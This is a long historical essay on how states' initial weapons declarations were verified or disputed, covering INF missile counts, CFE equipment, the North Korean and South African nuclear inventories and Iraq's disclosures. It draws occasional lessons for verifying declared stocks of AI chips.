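| State Department and CIA, before the Soviet declaration | 550–600 |
| Soviet declaration | 650 |
| State Department and CIA, after the declaration | 700 |
| Draft joint estimate of the US intelligence agencies | 950 |
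| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1,000–1,200 |

The Soviet Union had declared more missiles than the CIA expected but far fewer than the DIA expected. A party that wanted to hide missiles and knew the CIA's estimate could have declared 600 without surprising the agency, so the higher figure was some evidence of honesty. The CIA and the State Department then raised their estimates to 700. This may have been reasonable, but moving the estimates towards the declared figure made them a weaker check on it.

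The DIA kept its estimate. According to the Tribune's sources, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the agency's director to lower his number, and he replied that no new intelligence justified it. One source claimed the director had been told that a high figure could endanger the treaty. The story relies on anonymous officials in a bitter political fight, but it illustrates a real risk that once a government has decided it wants an agreement, its analysts will be pressured to confirm the other side's figures.

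### What the Senate did about the gap

Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, used the DIA's estimate to argue that the Soviet Union was already violating it. He said the Soviet declaration of only 650 missiles meant that Moscow intended to "cheat on a massive scale", the Los Angeles Times (1988) reports. By one account in the CIA file, he estimated that 165 to 300 missiles were hidden. He asked President Reagan to suspend the ratification debate until the agencies had settled their dispute, although the DIA's figure was still a draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Defenders Fire Back at Helms*.

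Helms had a point about the limits of American intelligence. In November 1987, after a three-year study, the House Intelligence Committee had named undeployed missiles as a gap in US surveillance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*. The finding showed that the United States couldn't rule out a hidden stock, but not that one existed.

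The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called a closed hearing with the CIA's director, William Webster. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact* reports that Secretary of State George Shultz conceded in public that the treaty might not contain airtight assurances against Soviet cheating. The administration defended the treaty without trying to prove that 650 was right. Carlucci argued that a hidden stock would quickly lose its military value because the Soviet Union couldn't test it. His predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, told Helms that he didn't know whether there were 200 more missiles, but that any hidden ones would soon be unreliable.

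Most senators accepted this argument, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, five weeks before the first inspector arrived at a Soviet base. No one has since found a large hidden stock of SS-20s, even though the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and left many of the bases in independent Belarus and Ukraine. The DIA's estimate was probably much too high, but the senators could not have known that when they voted.

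### Why a ban could tolerate an uncertain count

Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms-control adviser, gave the fullest version of the administration's argument in a speech reprinted in the CIA file. He said verification had to detect any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond, but did not have to find every missile. The Soviet Union might hide some SS-20s, he argued, but it could not keep a militarily significant force without testing the missiles, training crews and maintaining bases, and the United States would notice those activities.

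A ban also makes what inspectors or satellites find easier to interpret. In October 1986, Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed in principle that each side could keep 100 intermediate-range warheads, which for the Soviets meant 33 SS-20s. If an American satellite had photographed an SS-20 under that plan, analysts would have had to determine whether it was one of the permitted 33. Under the ban, any SS-20 left after the deadline was a violation. Nitze said that a planned treaty on long-range missiles would need inspections of suspect sites because it would limit missiles instead of banning them.

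The United States could have demanded the right to inspect any site under the INF Treaty, but Nitze explained that it chose not to because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right in the United States. The American government accepted less certainty about the Soviet count to keep its own secrets.

Helms replied that hidden missiles could still be useful, for example if the Soviet Union revealed them in a crisis to intimidate NATO. Even an unreliable missile might be enough for that. But the Soviet Union had little need to risk hiding missiles, because it could legally aim its SS-25 intercontinental missiles at the same targets. An article in the CIA file by an opponent of the treaty used this point to criticize the treaty, but it also weakens the case that the Soviet Union would cheat.

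The SS-25's first stage was essentially the same as the SS-20's, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987), and the Soviet Union assembled both missiles at the same plant in Votkinsk. A new SS-20 might therefore have left the plant disguised as part of an SS-25. The treaty let 30 American inspectors live at Votkinsk for up to 13 years and check what left the plant, an arrangement known as portal monitoring. They began on 2 July 1988. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II missiles.

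A Washington Post article from January 1988, also in the CIA file, describes the equipment planned for checking vehicles at the gate, which would not require inspectors to enter the assembly halls. Sensors would measure each vehicle's length and profile, and scales would weigh it. If a vehicle was large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, inspectors could look inside its cargo with an imaging machine, probably one that used X-rays.

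The inspectors also needed to trust data that crossed Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union needed to read the data to check that it wasn't being used for espionage. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had developed a method that allowed both. A computer would leave the data readable but divide it into blocks. It would encrypt the first block with a secret key, combine the result with the next block, encrypt that, and continue to the last block. The final 64-bit number would travel with the data. If anyone changed the data, the Americans would get a different number when they repeated the calculation. But anyone who held the key could also forge a record, so the Soviet Union could dismiss incriminating data as an American invention. Sandia's later designs brought in a third party to prevent this.

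Portal monitoring limited the damage a false declaration could do. If the Soviet Union had hidden 300 missiles in 1988, it could not easily have used its known plant to replace them as they aged or to add more. The United States could also demand, six times a year during the first three years, that the Soviet Union open the garages at an SS-25 base so that it could check by satellite that no SS-20s were inside.

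This reasoning applies only partly to AI chips. Inspectors at the gates of chip factories could keep a hidden stock from growing, as they did at Votkinsk. But a company can test and use hidden chips indoors, without anything as visible as a missile launch, so the stock would remain useful as long as the chips worked. Most agreements would also cap chips instead of banning them, because hospitals, banks and other businesses use them. An uncertain starting count would therefore matter more than it did for the SS-20.

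### The SS-23s of 1990

The INF Treaty also covered the SS-23, a single-stage Soviet missile with a shorter range. The Soviet Union's original memorandum implies a total of 200, all at Soviet bases and depots. Two of those bases were in East Germany, and none were in Bulgaria or Czechoslovakia.

In March 1990, East Germany disclosed that its own army had SS-23s. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia had them too, and together the three countries had about 70. The inspectors who visited Soviet bases in East Germany in 1988 could not have found these missiles, because the treaty gave them no right to enter East German bases.

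Moscow said that it had transferred the missiles before it signed the treaty, that they carried conventional warheads and that they belonged to its allies. The treaty covered only Soviet and American missiles, so in this view the Soviet Union had no duty to declare them. Washington accused Moscow of bad faith, saying that Soviet negotiators had kept quiet about the transfers throughout the talks. American officials also suspected that the Soviet Union had arranged to supply nuclear warheads for the missiles in wartime, which would have weakened the claim that they were simply its allies' property.

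The Soviet argument had a precedent on the American side. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles with nuclear warheads under American control. They were not on the American list either, and West Germany gave them up in a parallel move outside the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit*. But the Americans had not hidden the Pershings, and the two sides had argued about them openly before signing the treaty.

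The United States did not leave the treaty over the SS-23s, and the two governments never agreed on whether the Soviet Union should have declared them. The missiles became less important as the Warsaw Pact fell apart, and the countries that owned them eventually destroyed them, Slovakia in 2000 and Bulgaria in 2002. A rule requiring each party to declare missiles it had transferred to allies would have revealed the SS-23s in 1987. An AI agreement would need a similar rule for chips that a party has sold, lent or given to an ally shortly before the declaration date.

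### The CFE count and the weapons outside it

Twenty-two states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact each to keep up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. When it signed, each state declared how many of these weapons it had, which units held them and where. States with more than their share would have to destroy the surplus or convert it to civilian use.

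Before signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union moved equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. By its own account, this included about 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces. The treaty did not forbid the move, because the declarations covered only what was in the area at signature. However, the move left the Soviet Union with far fewer weapons to destroy, and Western governments worried that it could bring the equipment back later.

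The Soviet Union had also transferred three motorised rifle divisions from the army to the navy, as coastal defence forces. It claimed that the treaty's limits did not cover their weapons or those of the naval infantry, because the states had agreed to leave naval forces out of the talks. All 21 other signatories disagreed, pointing out that the treaty counted tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery on land in the area whichever service owned them, and that its short list of exceptions did not include the navy.

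| Weapons | In coastal defence and naval infantry | Soviet limit under the treaty | Disputed weapons as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 933 | 13,150 | 7% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,725 | 20,000 | 9% |
| Artillery pieces | 1,080 | 13,175 | 8% |

The US government refused to submit the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union backed down. The Soviet Union settled the dispute on 14 June 1991 with a legally binding statement in Vienna. It could leave the 3,738 weapons with the navy, but it would remove the same number from its other forces in the area, so that its total stayed within the limits even if the naval weapons counted. It did not have to admit that its reading of the treaty had been wrong. It also made a separate political pledge to destroy or convert, by the end of 1995, 14,500 of the weapons it had moved east of the Urals.

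The disputes over the SS-20 and the naval divisions needed different remedies. Both governments agreed on what counted as an SS-20 missile, but the United States could not confirm that the Soviet Union had listed them all. Only access to undeclared sites could have narrowed that doubt, and neither government wanted to grant it. The naval dispute was about whether certain tanks belonged in the Soviet total, so the Soviet Union could count them honestly and still leave them out. Another count by inspectors would not have resolved the disagreement. Diplomats settled it in Vienna before any CFE inspection took place.

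The SS-23 dispute combined the two problems. The Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about whether an ally's missiles counted, but the Americans could not raise the question in 1987 because they didn't know the missiles had been transferred. If governments had to list disputed items separately, with their reasons for leaving them out, the other parties could at least argue over a known number. Such a list could include chips in classified data centres and chips that one country owns and another rents.

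The CFE's baseline inspections began in July 1992 and lasted four months. Inspectors had visited every site under the INF Treaty, but the CFE required each state to accept only about one inspection for every five units and facilities it had declared, so a state that declared fewer faced fewer inspections. Inspectors could ask to search undeclared places within the treaty area, but the host could refuse if it offered some other assurance that nothing was hidden there. By the end of 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons. The treaty gave inspectors no right to go east of the Urals, so they could not check how much equipment the Soviet Union had moved there.

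## North Korea and South Africa, whose first nuclear inventories were tested against physical evidence

The INF and CFE inspectors could count the weapons in front of them, but they had little means of checking how many a country had built in earlier years. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes check past production, because making plutonium or enriched uranium leaves waste, residues and plant records that should be consistent with one another. In the early 1990s, the IAEA used such evidence to test the first declarations of North Korea and South Africa. At first, neither country's figures matched the evidence. The IAEA eventually accepted South Africa's declaration but reported North Korea to the UN Security Council.

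### The initial report and the material balance

States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) must sign a safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that they aren't using nuclear material for weapons. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, each state must send the IAEA an initial report listing all the nuclear material the agreement covers. South Africa's agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and on 30 October the country reported its stock as of 30 September.

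Inspectors test the report's correctness by weighing and sampling the declared material. To test its completeness, they have to trace the material balance back to the day each plant started, when the stock was zero, because the plants may have run for years before the report.

The IAEA was still working out this distinction at the time. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former inspectors by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one participant recalls a long discussion in Director General Hans Blix's office about whether a correct report was by definition complete. Those present decided to name both correctness and completeness.

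### Ninety grams of plutonium

A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. Making a bomb requires chemically separating several kilograms of it from the used fuel. In its initial report of 4 May 1992, North Korea listed a small reactor at Yongbyon that had been running since 1986, and a nearly finished separation plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It said it had run the plant only once, in 1990, on a few damaged fuel rods. According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), these rods reportedly contained about 130 grams of plutonium, of which North Korea recovered about 90. Albright calculates that this corresponds to about 70 rods, when the reactor held roughly 7,700.

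Inspectors sampled the separated plutonium, the stored waste and the residue inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States then tested whether all the material could have come from one campaign.

They could date the residue because one form of plutonium, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so freshly purified plutonium starts with almost none. After *t* years, the ratio of the two is:

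americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(*t*/14) − 1

That comes to about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had purified all its plutonium in the spring of 1990, every sample from the summer of 1992 should have given an age of just over two years. Albright reports that the results instead pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The laboratories also compared the share of plutonium-240 in the samples' plutonium. That share grows the longer fuel is irradiated, and chemical separation doesn't change it, so the traces of plutonium in the waste should have matched the separated product. They didn't, which implied that at least some of the waste came from other fuel. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match. There should be other waste, left from separating the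 declared plutonium, and other plutonium, separated from the fuel that produced the declared waste.

The plutonium's composition also suggested that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed, and therefore contained more plutonium.

North Korea replied that the new waste had mixed with old waste from 1975, when it had separated a few grams of plutonium from research-reactor fuel. It also said the IAEA had ignored how unevenly the fuel was irradiated across the reactor. Both explanations were possible in principle, but North Korea provided few operating records to support them. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought its account of the reactor could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes.

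Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in initial reports are common, and that closer investigation normally clears them up. In this case it didn't, and he could not tell from the analyses whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. A speck of dust from a large batch has the same composition as one from a small batch, so the samples could show that another batch existed but not how big it was. The inspectors considered two scenarios. If North Korea had separated more fuel from its research reactor than it declared, the missing plutonium was a few tens of grams at most. If it had secretly unloaded fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, the amount could be several kilograms.

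Albright used the reactor's history to estimate the second possibility. American officials said that the reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Judging by similar British reactors, that was long enough to unload about half the core, or 25 tonnes of fuel, with one refuelling machine, or all 50 tonnes with two. The isotopes in the IAEA's samples implied that each tonne held about 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium. The unloaded fuel could therefore have contained 7 to 14 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs and at least 70 times what North Korea said it had recovered. But the calculation shows only what was possible, and Albright warned that such estimates may be high because no analyst wanted to underestimate the danger. Nautilus Institute's *The North Korean Plutonium Stock, Mid-2005* gives a later worst-case estimate of 8 to 9 kilograms from the same reactor. It also says that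 American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether North Korea's research reactor had produced up to two kilograms more or only a few hundred grams.

### What the waste sites could have shown

Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, North Korea's declared 90 grams would have left about 18 cubic metres, while 7 to 14 kilograms would have left 1,400 to 2,800. Inspectors could therefore have used the volume of waste to tell whether North Korea had separated grams or kilograms, which they could not tell from the laboratory samples.

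American satellite photographs showed two places near the Radiochemical Laboratory that looked like waste stores. One was a building 50 metres long, which had two storeys in early pictures and was connected to the laboratory by trenches, apparently for pipes. In later pictures, earth covered the lower storey. The other was an outdoor site with the pattern of round and square holes that the Soviet Union used for waste from research reactors it supplied. North Korea had covered this site with soil and planted trees and shrubs there. The waste site it declared nearby was new and hardly used.

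Samples from the building could have shown whether it held the waste that matched the declared plutonium or waste from undeclared reprocessing campaigns. Inspectors could have used samples from the outdoor site to check North Korea's account of the research reactor. If both sites had been empty, the inspectors would have learned less, since North Korea could have moved the waste.

Two IAEA officials had already been inside the building in September 1992. North Korea had promised broad access, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the country's foreign minister told American visitors the IAEA could see facilities, "even those not on the initial inventory". The officials saw a one-storey building with some military equipment. They had no instruments for finding a hidden basement and did not yet have the satellite evidence of one.

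### The request for special inspections

When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused. It said both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party, meaning American intelligence. The IAEA replied that a military site is not exempt from inspection if there is reason to think it matters for safeguards, and offered to discuss how to protect secrets. Blix first tried to arrange an informal visit under North Korea's own invitation, because the IAEA had never carried out a special inspection of an undeclared site and he expected a formal request to be more dramatic.

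He made the formal request on 9 February 1993. Special inspections need the state's consent. If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of selected member states, can declare the access essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it, under a rule cited in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The Board did so on 25 February, after seeing the satellite pictures in a closed session.

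On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April, the IAEA Board found that North Korea had breached its safeguards agreement by refusing information and access, and reported it to the Security Council. The IAEA said its findings pointed to undeclared plutonium, but the formal conclusion was only that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had gone to weapons.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, just before it was due to take effect, but the waste sites stayed closed. In May 1994, it began unloading the reactor, which destroyed another piece of evidence. The IAEA wanted to select a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core and measure how long they had been there. Rods in place since 1986 would have supported North Korea's claim that it had never replaced the core, while rods from 1989 would have contradicted it. North Korea instead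 offered samples from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from. It emptied the reactor in less than a month, faster than American and IAEA officials had expected.

Former US President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would stop running the reactor and the separation plant in exchange for two new power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. IAEA inspectors verified the freeze. However, the agreement let North Korea put off resolving the dispute over its initial report until a large part of the new reactors was complete. The arrangement broke down in 2002, before construction reached that point, and North Korea left the NPT the following year. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

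### The declaration of 2008

North Korea made another declaration in June 2008, as part of talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The text was never made public, but according to press reports it listed about 37 or 38 kilograms of plutonium, of which about 31 had been separated. American estimates went up to about 50 kilograms. The difference of about 12 kilograms was close to the amount in dispute since 1992, although that may be a coincidence.

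North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records. American analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on some of the pages, suggesting a possible second, undeclared route to a bomb. The records also needed checking against physical samples, but the two governments disagreed about whether North Korea had accepted sampling. The United States said in October 2008 that it had, partly in an oral understanding, and removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In November, North Korea said it had accepted only site visits, document checks and interviews with technicians. The talks ended in December without a written protocol, and North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors in April 2009. 38 North's *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020) warns that any misunderstanding in a future agreement could destroy trust and cause the agreement to collapse.

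### South Africa's missing uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, then took them apart before joining the NPT. It melted down the uranium and moved the last of it back to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect. Its initial report listed the uranium, but the government did not say how it had used the material.

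Natural uranium contains only 0.711% uranium-235, the type that bombs need. An enrichment plant splits it into a small product with a larger share and a large amount of leftover material, known as tails, with a smaller one. Uranium is highly enriched once the share reaches 20%. South Africa had made all of its highly enriched uranium at a pilot plant near Pretoria, so inspectors could try to work out the total from a balance:

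uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the tails

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy in this balance, and another at a second, larger plant that made fuel for power stations. The operators had measured their valuable product carefully, but they considered the tails almost worthless and had no formal programme for measuring them.

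*Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) shows how much the measurement uncertainty mattered. The pilot plant left about 370,600 kilograms of tails, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456% and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Multiplying the weight by the error gives 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Doubling that for roughly 95% confidence gives a margin of plus or minus 526 kilograms, the figure South Africa published. On Cochran's figures, 526 kilograms is enough for about nine bombs of the simple design South Africa had used.

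South Africa said that the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of this, at most 105 kilograms. Cochran infers that the declared stock was smaller than the balance implied, so some uranium appeared to be missing. The discrepancy was well within the measurement error, so it was not evidence of cheating. But 105 kilograms was almost enough for two bombs, so the balance could not rule cheating out.

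### Rebuilding fifteen years of production

Rich Hooper, an IAEA statistician who worked on the case, needed a method that did not depend on the tails, so he used the pilot plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have made. South Africa still had records from the mid-1970s, although the safeguards agreement required it to keep them for only five years. It first offered only the pilot plant's operating records, and added both plants' accounts when the team said these were not enough. The records covered which parts of the plant were running, what went in and came out, and, from 1980, how much electricity it used.

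Cochran's reconstruction of the plant's history shows why the details mattered.

| What the pilot plant was doing, late 1974 to February 1990 | Months |
|---|---|
| Operating in part while still under construction | 27 |
| Running up to full operation, before highly enriched uranium came out | 25 |
| Shut down after an accident | 8 |
| Making low-enriched uranium for power stations | 6 |
| Making highly enriched uranium | 115.5 |

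If an outsider had estimated the plant's output from its capacity alone, assuming it had made highly enriched uranium throughout, the estimate would have been too high by more than half. Even in the productive months, output varied as the operators replaced equipment, and chemical reactions in the gas consumed some of the uranium. Hooper says in the PNNL interviews the team would have had no chance without the scientists who had worked on those problems and could explain them.

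He also says nobody told him the declared figure until he had produced his own. This protected his estimate from the kind of pressure that American analysts may have felt over the SS-20.

Because the records came from the party under inspection, the team also had to consider whether they were forged. South Africa let the team take some pages abroad, where laboratories in several countries dated the paper and ink and agreed that the documents matched their stated age. Hooper was already convinced they were genuine, because he had read enough of the logs to recognise the habits of the people who wrote them. A forger would also have had to make 15 years of electricity, feed and product figures consistent with one another.

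The waste was harder to measure. Demetrius Perricos, who led the later weapons inspections, describes thousands of drums stacked on a hill, with cobras among them. The team wanted a random sample, but drums in the last row were difficult to reach.

By September 1993, re-examining the records had considerably reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's feed, products and tails were consistent, and that the highly enriched uranium the plant could have made matched the declared amount. The IAEA did not say there how many kilograms remained unexplained.

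### The disclosure of the weapons programme

On 24 March 1993, almost 17 months after the initial report, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. Perricos says that the IAEA would otherwise have had to raise the subject itself, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed.

The announcement gave a reason for the large stock, but the inspectors now had a second account to check. They compared the records of the Atomic Energy Corporation with those of Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium sent to Armscor had come back. They also matched the serial numbers on surviving bomb parts to each weapon's logbooks. The government had destroyed most of the classified documents in the week before the speech, so the inspectors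 could not check everything the programme had done.

The disclosure also showed that inspectors had missed two shafts in the Kalahari desert, which South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests in the 1970s. A team had visited the site, a military range, in 1992 after receiving information about it. The team saw a corrugated-metal building on a concrete floor, which its hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. It took samples and correctly reported no evidence of nuclear tests, but its report did not mention the shafts. In July 1993, inspectors watched South Africa fill them with sand and concrete.

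By September 1993, the IAEA had not resolved the discrepancy at South Africa's second enrichment plant. It had given this discrepancy a lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. Armscor had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it received, which it regarded as ordinary metal. South Africa also withheld shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers. The IAEA accepted these gaps partly because none of them involved material that could be used directly in a bomb. South Africa did not publish the size of its stock of highly enriched uranium, and according to Creamer Media's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says*, the level of enrichment remains secret.

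### Why only one account closed

North Korea's discrepancy was more suspicious than South Africa's from the start. South Africa's could have come from poor measurement of the enrichment tails. Samples from North Korea contradicted its claim of a single reprocessing campaign, and more accurate measurement would not have removed the contradiction. North Korea had also buried the sites where inspectors might have found the answer. Even so, its figures could conceivably have had an innocent explanation, which only North Korea could have supplied.

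South Africa had records that explained its figures and people who could interpret them. It let inspectors go anywhere they asked and talk to the staff. By September 1993, the IAEA had made 22 missions to the country and inspected individual sites more than 150 times. North Korea also received inspectors and at first cooperated well, but it stopped when they began asking about undeclared sites rather than the declared material. AI developers' job logs could serve some of the same purposes as South Africa's plant records, though it is less clear that a training run leaves any physical trace like the americium in North Korea's plutonium.

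The two governments also had different reasons to answer. South Africa had already given up its bombs and wanted to end its isolation, so it had more to gain from being believed than from keeping its remaining secrets. If North Korea had hidden kilograms of plutonium, an honest answer would have exposed the breach and might have led to the loss of the material. If it had hidden only grams, it may still have wanted its enemies to suspect that it had a bomb. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of how much plutonium it had.

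South Africa also cooperated selectively. It showed inspectors its uranium while hiding its weapons programme, but its uranium account turned out to be consistent. A party can apparently keep some important secrets and still satisfy inspectors about its stock, provided the secrets don't affect the balance. Kelley (2023), who took part in weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, cautions that earlier cases provide no single template for the next one.

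### The Additional Protocol

North Korea's refusal showed that special inspections were of little use against an unwilling state. Asking for one amounted to an accusation, and the Board could not force the state to accept it. In Iraq, inspectors had visited four declared locations at a research centre with hundreds of buildings, and missed a weapons programme that had started in other buildings there. In December 1993, the Board endorsed a plan to strengthen safeguards, which Hooper later managed. It was called Programme 93+2 because he was supposed to finish within two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. The part that needed new legal powers took until May 1997, when the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol.

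Under the protocol, states must declare not just nuclear material but also every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, certain research, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors then have more facts to compare and a better chance of noticing that something is missing.

It also makes wider access a normal part of inspection. The IAEA can ask to visit any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if its inspectors are already there. It can take environmental samples, such as swipes of dust, and doesn't need to accuse the state of anything first. The protocol counts waste stores next to a nuclear plant as part of the site, so the IAEA would have had a much stronger claim to enter the building at Yongbyon. North Korea could still have denied that the building was a waste store, or refused entry.

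The IAEA's rights are narrower away from declared sites. It can ask to take samples at a specific place, but a state that can't provide access may offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer the agency's question. One former inspector complains in the PNNL interviews that newspapers describe the protocol as access "anytime, anywhere", which is closer to what South Africa volunteered. States can also choose not to adopt the protocol, and North Korea never accepted one. South Africa's took effect in 2002.

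## Iraq and Syria, whose declarations stayed in dispute for years

Iraq, like South Africa, got rid of secret weapons before inspectors could see them. South Africa could show inspectors the uranium from its dismantled bombs, but Iraq kept few records and little that anyone could weigh, so for 12 years it could not prove that the weapons were gone. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly because of quantities missing from Iraq's accounts, and found no stockpile. Ten years later, Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped to destroy them, but Syria had left part of its programme out of the declaration.

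### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the declaration and supervise the destruction, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. In April 1991, Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and denied having any biological weapons.

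That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had left out of its declaration. This brought its real stock closer to the declared one, but no outsiders witnessed the destruction, and when Iraq admitted it in March 1992, it had few documents to show how much it had destroyed.

Iraq then submitted a series of reports titled "full, final and complete disclosure", including five on biological weapons alone. The first, in May 1992, described only defensive research. UNSCOM then learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but said it had not put them into weapons. A month later, Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had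 filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. International experts who reviewed the fifth disclosure, from September 1997, still found it incomplete.

Iraq's later disclosures were closer to the truth, but each one also proved that Iraq had lied in the one before. Inspectors therefore had good reason not to believe Iraq even when it had little left to hide.

### The anthrax and nerve gas accounts

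Iraq eventually declared that it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and had destroyed all of it. UNSCOM calculated that Iraq could have produced about 24,000 litres, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council*.

| Anthrax | Litres |
|---|---|
| Iraq's declared production | about 8,500 |
| Destruction that inspectors had measured | none |
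| Declared but unverified | about 8,500 |
| What Iraq could have produced, by UNSCOM's estimate | about 24,000 |
| Possible undeclared production | up to about 15,500 |

The last line shows what the equipment could have produced if it had run at full capacity throughout, which South Africa's enrichment plant did not. Hans Blix, who by 2002 led UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), said there was not enough evidence that Iraq had produced no more than 8,500 litres.

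Iraq's accounts for chemical agents came much closer to balancing. An appendix published by the Parliament of Australia gives a declared production of 3,859 tonnes. Iraq had put 3,315 tonnes into weapons, discarded 130 tonnes in the 1980s and had 412.5 tonnes left in bulk after the 1991 war. UNSCOM destroyed all of this remainder except 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX, which Iraq said it had destroyed itself. (The three entries also add up to 1.5 tonnes less than total production, which may be a coincidence or the same VX entered twice.)

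The missing VX was only 0.04% of production, but other entries were far less certain. According to the appendix, Iraq used an estimated 80% of the agent in its weapons, or 2,652 tonnes, during its war with Iran in the 1980s. If the true share was 79%, another 33 tonnes survived that war, which is 22 times the missing VX. In January 2003, Blix told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document which suggested that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it had declared, a difference of about 1,000 tonnes of agent.

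Inspectors could not fully account even for items that can be counted individually. The same appendix lists a shortfall of 2,552, or 2%, among the 127,941 filled and empty chemical munitions that Iraq declared. The Arms Control Association reports that UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported, yet UNMOVIC still wrote that Iraq might have kept some.

### How "unaccounted for" became "still exists"

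UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and UNMOVIC's did not start work there until 27 November 2002. For the years in between, UNMOVIC had to rely on sources such as overhead images, according to a work programme published by the Acronym Institute. UNMOVIC drew its list of open questions largely from UNSCOM's reports and Iraq's declarations.

In November 2002, the Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to submit a new, accurate and complete declaration. It warned that false statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would put Iraq in further breach. On 7 December, Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages, which resolved few of the open questions. But even a truthful declaration would have left those questions open if Iraq had destroyed its weapons without keeping records.

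The Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, so a gap in its accounts could count as a failure to comply even if no weapons remained. The American government went further, stating in an intelligence estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had not accounted for materials that could produce more than 25,000 litres of anthrax. Secretary of State Colin Powell used a similar figure at the Security Council a week later. UNSCOM had estimated what Iraq could have made, but many listeners now took the figure to be a stock that Iraq was hiding. Blix told the Council in February that nobody should jump to the conclusion that missing items existed, though he could not exclude the possibility.

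A gap is evidence of hidden weapons only if it would be less likely without them. Suppose a country hiding anthrax would leave such a gap 95% of the time, and a country that had destroyed its anthrax without keeping records would leave one 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the gap should raise their estimate that the country is hiding anthrax only from 50% to about 51%. Iraq's history of lying was better evidence, because a government that had hidden a biological programme for four years might do so again. However, Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt after the weapons were gone, since Iran might have feared a clearly disarmed Iraq less.

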